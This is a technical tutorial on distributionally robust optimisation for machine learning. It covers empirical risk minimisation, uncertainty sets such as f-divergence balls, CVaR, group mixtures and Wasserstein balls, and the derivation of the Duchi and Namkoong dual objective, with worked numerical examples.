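# Distributionally robust optimisation: training models to perform evenly across subpopulations and under distribution shift

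## Average loss and the worst-case alternative

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of training statistical and machine-learning models. Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, whereas DRO searches for the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. Users must therefore decide beforehand which distributions the model should withstand. Statisticians, control engineers and operations researchers worked with versions of the idea for decades before machine-learning researchers took it up. Machine-learning researchers are interested in DRO because they worry that a model with a low average loss may serve part of the population badly, and that the data in use may differ from the training data.

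### What ordinary training minimises

A loss function puts a number on each mistake. If $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters and $x$ for an example, $\ell(\theta; x)$ is large when the model does badly on $x$. It might be the squared error of a forecast, or simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Ideally a developer would minimise the expected loss over the whole population, but nobody observes the whole population. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out the standard substitute. Examples arrive independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the developer minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples in the training set:

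$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and least-squares regression is a familiar case. The argument for ERM is that if the average training loss converges to the true expected loss for all the candidate models at once as the sample grows, then with enough data the model ERM selects has close to the lowest expected loss among them.

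That guarantee covers only the average loss under one distribution. Suppose model A has loss 1 on 90% of examples in a population and loss 5 on the other 10%. Its average loss is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$. Model B has loss 1.5 on the majority and 2 on the minority, so its average is 1.55. ERM selects A, although B cuts the minority's loss by more than half. With nine majority examples for every minority one, a change of 0.1 in the majority's loss changes the average as much as a change of 0.9 in the minority's.

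Real models show such gaps. In *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, a standard image network reached 92.34% accuracy overall on the UTKFace dataset but 65.91% on the worst subgroup. On another dataset, CelebA, the same type of network had a gap of only 7.51 percentage points, so the size of the problem depends a good deal on the data. The gap can also widen over time. *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) gives the example of voice assistants that struggle with some accents. Speakers who get poor service use the product less and contribute less data, so their speech counts for even less when the next model is trained.

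### A changed mix, a hidden subpopulation, a new environment

Three different problems can lie behind a reassuring average, and they leave the developer knowing different things.

In the easiest case, each example has a group label and only the group proportions are uncertain. A company might train on customers in one region and then expand to another where the minority group makes up a larger share. If that share is $q$, model A has expected loss $1 + 4q$ and model B has $1.5 + 0.5q$.

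| Minority share | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (training) | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.75 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The two lines cross at $q = 1/7$, or about 14%. A developer who is sure the share will stay below that has good reason to keep A.

Often, though, nobody has labelled the groups. The developer can see that a tenth of the examples have loss 5 but not whether they share an accent, a scanner or nothing at all. Researchers in medical imaging call this hidden stratification, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) *Beyond Metadata* (2026)

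 points out that the failures that matter clinically do not always line up with the metadata developers have. The proportions need not change at all for this to be a problem. What the developer lacks is any way to name the people who bear the errors, and so the protection has to cover every subpopulation above some size.

The last problem is distribution shift, where the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution. The mix of groups may change, but so may the inputs themselves, or the relation between inputs and correct answers. If a developer has examples from the new environment, even unlabelled ones, domain adaptation methods can reweight the training data to resemble it. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that the target distribution is usually unknown before the model is in use.

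They also simulated a shift by training linear classifiers on 100 points, labelled by which side of a plane each point fell on, with a tenth of the labels flipped. They then tested the classifiers with the plane tilted by increasingly large angles. ERM had the lowest average loss with no tilt, but the most robust of the DRO models did best under large tilts. The table shows the same crossover as the minority's share changes.

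### The minimax problem

DRO replaces the single training distribution with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of distributions that the model should withstand. In words: choose $\theta$ to minimise the largest expected loss over all distributions $Q$ in the set. In symbols:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; X)]$$

The symbol $\sup$ (supremum) means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if there is no largest. For a fixed model, the inner quantity is its worst-case risk. Suppose $\mathcal{U}$ contains every mix in which the minority makes up at most 30%. Model A then has worst-case risk 2.2 and model B has 1.65, so DRO selects B. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the training distribution, the problem reduces to ERM. The result therefore depends on $\mathcal{U}$, which researchers most often define as all distributions within some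 distance of the training data.

One can read the formula as a game between a learner, who picks the model, and an adversary, who sees the model and then picks the distribution on which its loss is highest. The adversary is a name for the inner maximisation and need not represent a real attacker. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the adversary's move, for a common family of uncertainty sets, as reweighting the training examples, with a limit on how much the weights can change. The weights cannot be negative and must average 1. To raise the minority's share from 10% to 30%, the adversary gives each minority example weight 3 and each majority example weight $0.7/0.9$, or about 0.78. Without the limit, the adversary could put all the weight on the example with the highest loss.

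The adversary's choice depends on the model, which keeps the learner from simply neglecting a different group instead. If a model has a loss of 3 on the majority and 1 on the minority, the adversary chooses the mix in the set with no minority examples. Słowik and Bottou illustrate the result with a linear classifier serving two subpopulations. Compared with ERM, DRO raised accuracy on the minority from 58% to 82% and lowered accuracy on the majority from 97% to 83%.

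In a sense, a developer could replace DRO by picking suitable weights for the distributions once and then training in the ordinary way. Słowik and Bottou prove that, for finitely many distributions and a differentiable expected loss, any DRO solution is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of the average loss on some fixed mixture of them. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), that point also minimises the mixture's average loss. But the right mixture depends on the loss and the uncertainty set, so a developer usually cannot know it in advance. For non-convex losses, the stationary point can even be a local maximum of the mixture's loss, though they suspect that this is seldom a problem for very large networks.

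### Where the idea came from

Abraham Wald introduced the minimax rule to statistics. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, began with theorems about two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain, and applied them to statistical decisions. In a book of the same title, Wald (1950) explained that a statistician who knows how probable each candidate distribution is can minimise the average risk over them. When these prior probabilities are unknown or do not exist, he thought it reasonable in general to minimise the maximum risk instead. He also showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax solution minimises the average risk for some "least favorable" prior. Słowik and Bottou's fixed mixture is closely related to that prior.

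Operations researchers came to the problem through planning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that Herbert Scarf is usually credited with pioneering DRO. In 1958 he studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed a harsher approach, robust optimisation, which drops probabilities and guards against the worst single value of each unknown quantity. Such plans can be overly cautious. DRO is less cautious than robust optimisation but more cautious than planning for the average. Early uncertainty sets contained every distribution with given moments, such as a mean and variance. Because very different distributions can share the same moments, researchers in the 2010s turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data.

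Control engineers designed controllers for the worst dynamics within a given distance of a reference model, and the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent studied agents who make decisions assuming that their model of the economy is wrong in the most damaging way. In machine learning, Słowik and Bottou cite Bagnell (2005) and Namkoong and Duchi (2016) on training against a neighbourhood of the training distribution. Much of the earlier optimisation work used the neighbourhood to allow for sampling error around one true distribution, whereas Duchi and Namkoong want to protect against populations that really are different.

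### The contrast with Huber's robust statistics

The vocabulary invites a confusion. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the statistician Peter Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers, and those methods have nearly the opposite aim. In Huber's contamination model the observed data come from

$$(1-\varepsilon)P_{\star} + \varepsilon H$$

where $P_{\star}$ is the clean distribution of interest, $H$ is an arbitrary source of bad data and $\varepsilon$ is its share. The statistician wants to fit $P_{\star}$ and limit the influence of $H$.

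If we estimate a single number under squared loss from 100 records, of which 90 equal 0 and 10 equal 10, ERM returns the mean, 1. A robust statistician who suspects that the ten are recording errors might use the median, 0. DRO instead moves the estimate up from the mean towards the midpoint, 5, as the uncertainty set grows. The largest squared error is 25 at the midpoint, compared with 81 at the mean. Duchi and Namkoong work out a general version with several groups and random noise, and find that the estimate again moves from the overall mean to the point that minimises the worst group's loss. Whether 0 or 5 is the better answer depends on whether the ten records are typing errors, to which DRO would give extra weight, or real people, whom the median would ignore.

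Blanchet and colleagues attribute the difference between robust statistics and DRO to when the distribution changes. In robust statistics, the data are corrupted before the statistician fits the model, but they still contain information about the clean distribution. It therefore makes sense to look for a favourable correction by minimising the loss over both the model and the plausible clean distributions. In DRO, the distribution changes after the model is chosen, when it is too late to make a correction, so the learner chooses the model with the smallest worst-case loss over plausible distributions.

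The mathematical set alone does not determine which kind of robustness is meant. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses Huber's mixture as a DRO uncertainty set, with the contamination arriving at deployment. If the loss is unbounded, the adversary can place its share $\varepsilon$ on ever worse examples, so the worst-case risk is infinite unless one restricts where that share may go.

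### What "uniform performance" means

Duchi and Namkoong use "uniform performance" to mean a bound on loss, not equal loss for everyone. If $\theta^{\star}$ solves the minimax problem, its expected loss under any distribution in the uncertainty set is at most its worst-case risk, and no other model has a smaller worst-case risk. A model with a loss of 3 on both groups would treat them equally, but DRO would still select model B, with losses of 1.5 and 2, because B's worst case is lower whatever mixes of the two groups the uncertainty set allows.

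The bound covers only the populations in the chosen set. With the minority's share capped at 30%, model B's bound is 1.65, which is below the minority's own loss of 2 because the set excludes a population made up entirely of the minority. To include that population, the set must let the adversary give each minority example a weight of 10, which raises the bound to 2. A better worst case also does not imply a better result in ordinary conditions, and at the training mix model B has the higher average loss of the two models.

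## Choosing which distributions to guard against

A DRO guarantee covers only the distributions in the uncertainty set, so the developer must first decide what might change. Most sets allow the adversary only to reweight examples already in the training data, and they differ in how freely it can do so. Wasserstein balls also allow it to move examples to values that nobody has observed. The comparisons below again use model A, which has a loss of 1 on the 90% majority and 5 on the 10% minority, and model B, which has losses of 1.5 and 2.

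### Balls of reweighted data

Let $P$ be the training distribution. The ratio $dQ/dP$ is the weight that another distribution $Q$ gives to an example. An f-divergence averages a penalty on these weights, and the uncertainty set contains every distribution whose average penalty is at most the radius $\rho$:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],\qquad \mathcal{U}=\{Q: D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho\}$$

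The function $f$ is convex, and $f(1)=0$ because an example whose weight is unchanged should add nothing to the divergence. The KL divergence uses $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$, the chi-squared divergence uses $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, and total variation uses $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$. Duchi and Namkoong halve the chi-squared function.

Raising the minority's share from 10% to 30% means weighting its examples by 3 and the rest by about 0.78, which gives a chi-squared divergence of $0.1\times 2^2+0.9\times 0.22^2$, or about 0.44. A ball of that radius gives model A a worst-case risk of 2.2, the same as an explicit cap of 30% on the minority's share. The choice of $f$ matters more when the adversary concentrates weight on very few examples. The table compares the minority's rise with giving one record out of 1,000 a fifth of the total weight.

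| Divergence | Minority rises from 10% to 30% | One record in 1,000 rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Chi-squared | 0.44 | 40 |

A total variation ball that includes the larger minority's distribution also includes a distribution in which a fifth of all cases look like a single record, which may be a typing error. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.44 is far too small to include that second distribution.

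KL and chi-squared balls contain only distributions over examples that occur in $P$. In training, $P$ is the sample, so if a hospital's scans all came from one brand of scanner, no reweighting will produce scans from another. Kuhn and colleagues point out that not every f-divergence has this restriction. A total variation ball can include distributions that put some probability on examples that never occurred, unless the developer rules this out separately, as Duchi and Namkoong do in their definition.

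A developer can use such a ball without knowing why the data might change. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of a hidden variable that affects both inputs and labels. If its distribution changes, the ball covers the resulting data distribution as long as that distribution stays within the radius. They do not say which changes in the hidden variable a given radius would cover.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

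Few people have an intuition for a chi-squared radius of 0.44. It is easier to decide that the model should work for any subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of users, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) turns that decision into an objective. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta;X)-\eta)_+\big]\right\}$$

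where $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative values into zero and $\inf$ (infimum) is the counterpart of the supremum for smallest values. The best $\eta$ is a threshold that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses from the rest, and the formula returns the average loss in that worst fraction. The uncertainty set behind it has a simple rule, namely that no example may receive a weight above $1/\alpha$:

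$$\mathcal{U}_\alpha=\left\{Q:\frac{dQ}{dP}\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\right\}$$

To see why this set consists of the subpopulations of size at least $\alpha$, suppose a subpopulation with distribution $Q$ makes up a share $\beta\ge\alpha$ of the population. Then $P=\beta Q+(1-\beta)R$, where $R$ is the distribution of everyone else. Since $R$ is never negative, $\beta Q$ never exceeds $P$. The weight $dQ/dP$ is therefore at most $1/\beta\le 1/\alpha$, so $Q$ is in the set.

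Conversely, when $\alpha<1$, any $Q$ in the set describes a subpopulation with share $\alpha$. To see this, define $R=(P-\alpha Q)/(1-\alpha)$. The cap on the weights keeps $R$ from being negative, and its total probability is 1, so $R$ is a proper distribution and $P=\alpha Q+(1-\alpha)R$. To find the largest expected loss, the adversary gives the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until the total probability reaches 1. This yields the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$, which is CVaR.

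At $\alpha=0.1$ the cap is 10. The adversary can put all the probability on the minority, so CVaR is 5 for model A and 2 for model B. At $\alpha=0.2$ the cap is 5, and the minority can make up only half of the new distribution. The other half has to come from the majority, so model A's CVaR is

$$0.5\times5+0.5\times1=3$$

and model B's is 1.75. The worst fifth of the population under model A is the whole minority plus a ninth of the majority.

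The worst tenth and the minority are identical in this example because everyone in the minority has the same loss, but real losses vary. Suppose that in a sample of 100 people, five of the ten minority members have a loss of 2 and five have a loss of 8, which still averages 5, and that five majority members have a loss of 10 because someone mistyped their records. The worst tenth is now those five majority members and the five minority members with a loss of 8, with an average loss of 9. CVaR is still an upper bound on the minority's average loss, but a loose one. The set also only partly protects subpopulations smaller than $\alpha$, since at $\alpha=0.1$ the adversary can raise a 1% subpopulation's share to at most 10%.

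CVaR is a limiting case of the f-divergence ball, in which weights up to $1/\alpha$ add nothing to the divergence and larger ones are forbidden. Duchi and Namkoong show that the worst-case risk for any other f-divergence ball is the largest value over certain mixtures of CVaRs at different levels, but say that it is hard to translate a radius into a subpopulation size. For example, a chi-squared ball needs a radius of 9 to include a distribution consisting only of the 10% minority, and at that radius the adversary can also raise a 1% subpopulation to a share of 31%.

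### Mixtures of labelled groups

If the data include group labels, the developer can describe the change much more narrowly. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples in group $g$, for $m$ groups. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{U}=\left\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}\beta_g P_g:\ \beta_g\ge0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}\beta_g=1\right\}$$

The expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the group losses, so the adversary maximises it by putting all the weight on the worst group. The worst-case risk is that group's loss, which is 5 for model A and 2 for model B. CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ gives the same values, but the worst group's loss does not depend on the size of the minority. If the minority made up only 1% of the population, CVaR at level 0.1 would fall to 1.4 for model A, while the worst group's loss would still be 5. In the sample with the mistyped records, the worst-case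 risk over the group set is 5 and CVaR is 9, because the adversary cannot pick out individuals within a group.

Groups can be defined by features of an image as well as by categories of people. In the Waterbirds dataset, a standard test for these methods, models must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model can reach high average accuracy by relying on the background. If the developer defines four groups by bird type and background, the possible mixtures include one in which all waterbirds are on land, where such a model does badly. Group DRO uses this set of mixtures, with an algorithm for updating the group weights that a later section describes.

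Using this set means assuming that each group's internal make-up stays the same and that the labels identify the right groups. If two kinds of patient share a group label and the model fails on one of them, the adversary cannot raise that kind's share within the group. The developer can also narrow the set by keeping the proportions $\beta$ within some distance of those in training, which makes sense when they have reliable information about the population the model will be used on.

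### Shifts in the inputs alone

All the sets so far can change the relation between inputs and labels. In many applications the developer expects only the inputs to change. A clinic in another town may see older patients, for instance, while a given set of symptoms still means the same disease. Write each example as an input $x$ and a label $y$. An input-only set, also known as a covariate-shift set, keeps the conditional distribution of the label fixed:

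$$\mathcal{U}_X=\left\{Q:\ Q(x,y)=Q_X(x)\,P(y\mid x),\ \ D_f(Q_X\,\|\,P_X)\le\rho\right\}$$

Here $P_X$ and $Q_X$ are the input distributions. The adversary's weights may depend on $x$ but not on $y$. The joint ball of the same radius contains every such reweighting, so the worst-case risk is at least as high under a joint shift as under an input shift.

The difference can be large when labels are noisy. Suppose that for every input, one label is correct 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and that nothing in the input tells the cases apart. A model that always predicts the likelier label has an error rate of 10% at every input, so its error rate stays at 10% however much the adversary changes the input distribution. Under joint CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can select exactly the cases with the unlikely label, which raises the error rate to 100%. A model that tosses a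 coin has an expected error of 50% on every case, so it scores better under the joint DRO objective. That objective guards against a distribution in which every input has the opposite label from the usual one, and here it favours a model that ignores everything the inputs reveal.

Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their joint formulation is more conservative than most domain adaptation methods, which consider only covariate shift. But an input-only set gives no protection when the relation between inputs and labels changes, as when a new treatment alters what a symptom predicts. It is also hard to apply when inputs are detailed, as photographs are, because nearly every training example has a different $x$. Weights that depend only on $x$ can then single out mislabelled examples just as joint weights can. The developer has to add a further restriction, such as requiring similar inputs to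 have similar weights. Experiments with such sets belong with the methods for missing group labels.

### Wasserstein balls

An f-divergence takes no account of how similar two examples are. If every photograph in a test set is slightly brighter than its counterpart in the training set, the KL divergence is infinite, because none of the new images occurred in training. The Wasserstein distance measures how far examples have moved. For a distance $d$ between examples and an exponent $p\ge1$,

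$$W_p(Q,P)=\left(\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[d(Z,\hat Z)^p\big]\right)^{1/p},\qquad \mathcal{U}=\{Q:W_p(Q,P)\le\rho\}$$

Each $\gamma$ is a transport plan, a joint distribution in which $\hat Z$ follows $P$ and $Z$ follows $Q$. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. A plan specifies how much sand to move from each place to each other place to turn one pile into the other, and the distance is the lowest transport cost of any plan.

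With $p=1$, moving a tenth of the examples by 3 units gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.3, the same as moving all of them by 0.3. Larger values of $p$ give more weight to long moves. In the limit as $p$ goes to infinity, the radius caps how far any example may move, and the two changes have distances of 3 and 0.3 respectively.

There is a simple bound for $p=1$. If the loss changes by at most $L$ when an example moves one unit, then moving the examples by $\rho$ units on average raises the expected loss by at most $L\rho$:

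$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]+L\rho$$

Kuhn and colleagues report that the bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear models. For these models, minimising the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on models whose loss changes quickly.

Wasserstein balls are attractive because they can contain distributions with values that don't appear in the sample. A KL ball around a finite sample never contains the true distribution of a continuous quantity such as blood pressure, since nearly all its possible values are missing from the sample. A Wasserstein ball does if its radius is large enough. But the developer has to choose a distance that captures plausible changes, which is difficult for images and text because, for example, two photographs of the same bird can differ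 in almost every pixel.

Wasserstein balls are also poorly suited to large changes in the mix of groups. If two groups lie a distance $D$ apart, raising the minority's share from 10% to 30% means moving 20% of the probability over that distance, which gives a Wasserstein distance of $0.2D$ with $p=1$. A radius large enough to cover this change may also let the adversary distort ordinary examples beyond recognition. With an f-divergence, the size of the change doesn't depend on how far apart the groups are.

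Wasserstein balls are also harder to compute with. Duchi and Namkoong note that researchers have found workable reformulations only in restrictive cases, and Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, know of none for neural networks. The usual substitute replaces the fixed radius with a penalty $\gamma$ per unit of movement. For each training example $z$, the algorithm searches for a nearby $z'$ that maximises $\ell(\theta;z')-\gamma\,d(z,z')$, typically with several gradient steps, and then trains the model on $z'$.

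### When the set is too large

A larger set extends the guarantee to more distributions, but the minimax problem considers only the worst of them, however implausible. Sets based on moments can include very implausible distributions. Suppose a planner knows only that demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. One distribution that fits puts 2% of the probability on a demand of 50, 2% on 150 and the rest on 100. Demand then has a 4% chance of being at least 50 units from the mean, which is the highest possible chance given what the planner knows. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the chance is less than one in a million. A planner with years of sales records could easily rule out the three-point distribution, but the set includes it, so the plan may have to allow for it.

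If the set contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the data no longer matter, and DRO becomes robust optimisation against the single worst outcome. Kuhn and colleagues describe a similar result for investment. As the radius of a Wasserstein ball around past returns goes to infinity, the best portfolio divides the money equally among all the assets, whatever the returns were. The coin-tossing classifier is also safe only because it makes no use of its data.

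A developer can keep the set of distributions plausible by using what they know about the shift. Group labels let them exclude arbitrary selections of individuals, and assuming a stable relation between inputs and labels excludes distributions where the labels have flipped. Each restriction makes the guarantee less pessimistic, but the guarantee fails if the restriction is wrong.

### Shifts between groups and inside them

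Mixtures of labelled groups are especially fragile for small groups. A few dozen training examples may give a poor picture of the group, and reweighting them does not add anything to the picture. Two methods from 2025 therefore put a Wasserstein ball around each group and allow any mixture of the distributions in those balls. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, define the set as

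$$\mathcal{U}=\left\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}\beta_gQ_g:\ \beta_g\ge0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}\beta_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\varepsilon_g\right\}$$

When every $\varepsilon_g$ is zero, the set contains only mixtures of the labelled groups. Bounding the distance $W_\infty$ limits how far any example can move. The method measures movement between the neural network's internal representations of two images rather than between their pixels, and it does not allow labels to change. The radius is $\varepsilon_g=\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so examples in a group of 100 can move ten times as far as those in a group of 10,000. During training, the method shifts each example's representation in the direction that raises its loss, up to the limit, and gives more weight to groups whose shifted examples have high losses. The objective is an upper bound on the worst-case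 risk over the set, so it may be somewhat too pessimistic.

To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the minority group between training and testing. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were the minority. The blond men in the training data wore no glasses, and those in the test data all did. Worst-group accuracy was 72.1% with the two-level set, 59.8% with Group DRO and 60.6% with the best of the other three methods. Average accuracy was about a percentage point lower than with Group DRO. On the original CelebA data, the gain in worst-group accuracy over Group DRO was only 1.1 points. The large gain came on a shift that the researchers had designed to occur within the minority, where their set gives the most protection.

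Konti and colleagues combined the same two levels, using $p=1$ and a penalty on movement, and included a single Wasserstein ball in their comparison. They predicted whether people in the Adult census dataset earned more than $50,000. They defined six groups by race and income, and changed the mix of education levels between training and testing.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average of the six group accuracies |
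|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8.2% | 54.7% |
| Single Wasserstein ball | 2.9% | 51.7% |
| Group DRO | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Wasserstein balls inside groups | 61.3% | 71.5% |

Guarding against a single ball of distributions did worse than training without robustness. Konti and colleagues attribute this to the majority groups, which dominate the distribution at the centre of the ball. But the way they defined the groups probably exaggerates the failure. Three of the six groups contain only high earners, so a model that predicts a low income for nearly everyone will be wrong in those three and right in the others, which fits an average close to 50%.

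The evidence that the extra balls help is weaker than the evidence that the group labels do. The 5-point gain over Group DRO is about the size of the variation between runs. Results also hardly changed as the penalty on movement went from 0.0001 to 8, which suggests that how far the examples moved depended more on the limited number of gradient steps than on the penalty.

Sets can have more levels than this. *TPO* (2026) deals with data in which people compare a language model's responses. It allows separate shifts in the proportions of the groups, the prompts within each group and people's preferences between responses to a given prompt.

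The table matches each problem to a set.

| What may change | Uncertainty set | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The proportions of known groups | Mixtures of labelled groups | Changes inside groups and groups without labels |
| The share of an unlabelled subpopulation of known minimum size | CVaR | Full protection for smaller subpopulations |
| The mix of examples, for unknown reasons | f-divergence ball (KL or chi-squared) | Examples absent from the training data |
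| The inputs, with a stable relation to labels | Input-only set | Changes in that relation |
| Examples, which move to nearby unseen values | Wasserstein ball | Large changes in the mix, unless the radius is large |
| Group proportions and the examples inside groups | Mixtures of Wasserstein balls | Entirely new groups |

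## The Duchi and Namkoong objective, step by step

Solving DRO over an f-divergence ball directly requires a search through distributions for every candidate model. Duchi and Namkoong replace that search with a minimisation over a single number, $\eta$, which the developer can carry out alongside the minimisation over $\theta$. The new form also makes it easier to see that DRO ignores losses below $\eta$ and gives the most weight to the largest losses.

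### From distributions to weights

For a fixed model, the worst-case risk over a ball of radius $\rho$ around the training distribution $P$ is the largest expected loss under any $Q$ in the ball. The adversary can search over the weights $L(x)=dQ/dP(x)$, also known as likelihood ratios, instead of over distributions:

$$\mathcal{R}_f(\theta)=\sup_{L\ge0}\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[L(X)\,\ell(\theta;X)]:\ \mathbb{E}_P[L(X)]=1,\ \mathbb{E}_P[f(L(X))]\le\rho\right\}$$

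The first constraint makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and the second limits the divergence. The adversary chooses one weight for each of the $n$ training examples. This is a large problem when $n$ is in the millions, but it is a convex one, because the objective is linear in the weights and the constraints are convex.

### Putting a price on the constraints

The next step is to let the adversary break the constraints and charge for it. Let $\lambda\ge0$ be the price of a unit of divergence and $\eta$ the price of a unit of total weight. The adversary now maximises

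$$\mathbb{E}_P[L\,\ell]+\lambda\big(\rho-\mathbb{E}_P[f(L)]\big)+\eta\big(1-\mathbb{E}_P[L]\big)$$

For weights that satisfy both constraints, the second term is at least zero and the third is exactly zero. The maximum is therefore at least the worst-case risk for any allowed multipliers, and the best multipliers make this upper bound as small as possible. Duchi and Namkoong rely on a theorem by Alexander Shapiro, which shows that for $\rho>0$ the smallest bound equals the worst-case risk.

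With the constraints gone, the adversary can choose the weight of each example separately. An example with loss $\ell$ and weight $t$ contributes $t(\ell-\eta)-\lambda f(t)$. The largest possible contribution is $\lambda f^*((\ell-\eta)/\lambda)$, where

$$f^*(s)=\sup_t\{st-f(t)\}$$

is the convex conjugate of $f$. Collecting the terms gives the dual form of the problem:

$$\mathcal{R}_f(\theta)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\ \eta}\Big\{\eta+\lambda\rho+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[f^*\big((\ell(\theta;X)-\eta)/\lambda\big)\big]\Big\}$$

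The original problem was a minimisation over models of a maximum over distributions. The inner maximisation is now a minimisation, so the two can be combined into a single minimisation. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the combined objective is jointly convex in $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$.

For the KL divergence, $f^*(s)=e^s-1$, and minimising over $\eta$ leaves

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\ell(\theta;X)/\lambda}\right]+\lambda\rho\right\}$$

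The exponential can let a few very large losses dominate the average. If large losses are so common that this average is infinite for every $\lambda$, the worst-case risk is also infinite.

### The Cressie-Read family

KL and chi-squared belong to a family of divergences that Noel Cressie and Timothy Read described in 1984. A number $k$ picks out the member:

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}$$

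At $k=2$ this is $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, the halved chi-squared function, and as $k$ approaches 1 it becomes the KL function. Duchi and Namkoong concentrate on $k>1$. Since the weights average 1, most of the formula cancels when one takes the expectation. As Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, write it, the limit on the divergence is just a limit on the average $k$-th power of the weights:

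$$\mathbb{E}_P[L^k]\le1+k(k-1)\rho$$

The $k$-th root of the right-hand side is a constant that will appear in the final formula, $c_k(\rho)=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$.

It remains to get rid of $\lambda$. The algebra is shortest for $k=2$, where $f_2^*(s)=\tfrac12\big[(s+1)_+^2-1\big]$. Substitute this into the dual form and write $\eta$ for what was previously $\eta-\lambda$. The expression to minimise becomes

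$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]+\lambda\left(\rho+\tfrac12\right)+\eta$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}{1+2\rho}}$$

and putting this value back leaves $\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}+\eta$. The same steps work for any $k>1$ and lead to the objective at the centre of the framework:

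$$\mathcal{R}_k(\theta)=\inf_{\eta}\left\{c_k(\rho)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta;X)-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}+\eta\right\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}$$

Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ count. The exponent $k_*$ controls how much the largest of them dominate, and it is 3 when $k=1.5$, 2 when $k=2$ and 4/3 when $k=4$. A lower $k$ therefore makes the objective more pessimistic. It also requires losses with lighter tails, because the worst-case risk is finite only if the average $k_*$-th power of the loss is finite. The radius $\rho$ appears only in the multiplier $c_k(\rho)$, which is 1 when $\rho=0$. In that case the infimum is the ordinary average loss, which the expression approaches as $\eta$ goes to minus infinity. If $k$ goes to infinity while the multiplier stays at $1/\alpha$, the exponent falls to 1 and the formula becomes CVaR.

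Some applications maximise a reward instead of minimising a loss. For these, *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) derives a corresponding formula, in which only rewards below a threshold contribute to the objective.

### Why only losses above the threshold count

The adversary raises the expected loss by moving weight from examples with low losses to examples with high ones. If the radius is small, it can only trim the weights at the low end. With a larger radius some of those weights reach zero, and since weights can't be negative, there is nothing more to take from these examples. The threshold is the loss at which the weight reaches zero. For $k=2$ the worst-case weights are

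$$L(x)=\frac{(\ell(\theta;x)-\eta)_+}{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta;X)-\eta)_+\big]}$$

so an example's weight is proportional to how far its loss lies above $\eta$. If an example's loss is below $\eta$, a small change in it makes no difference to the worst-case risk.

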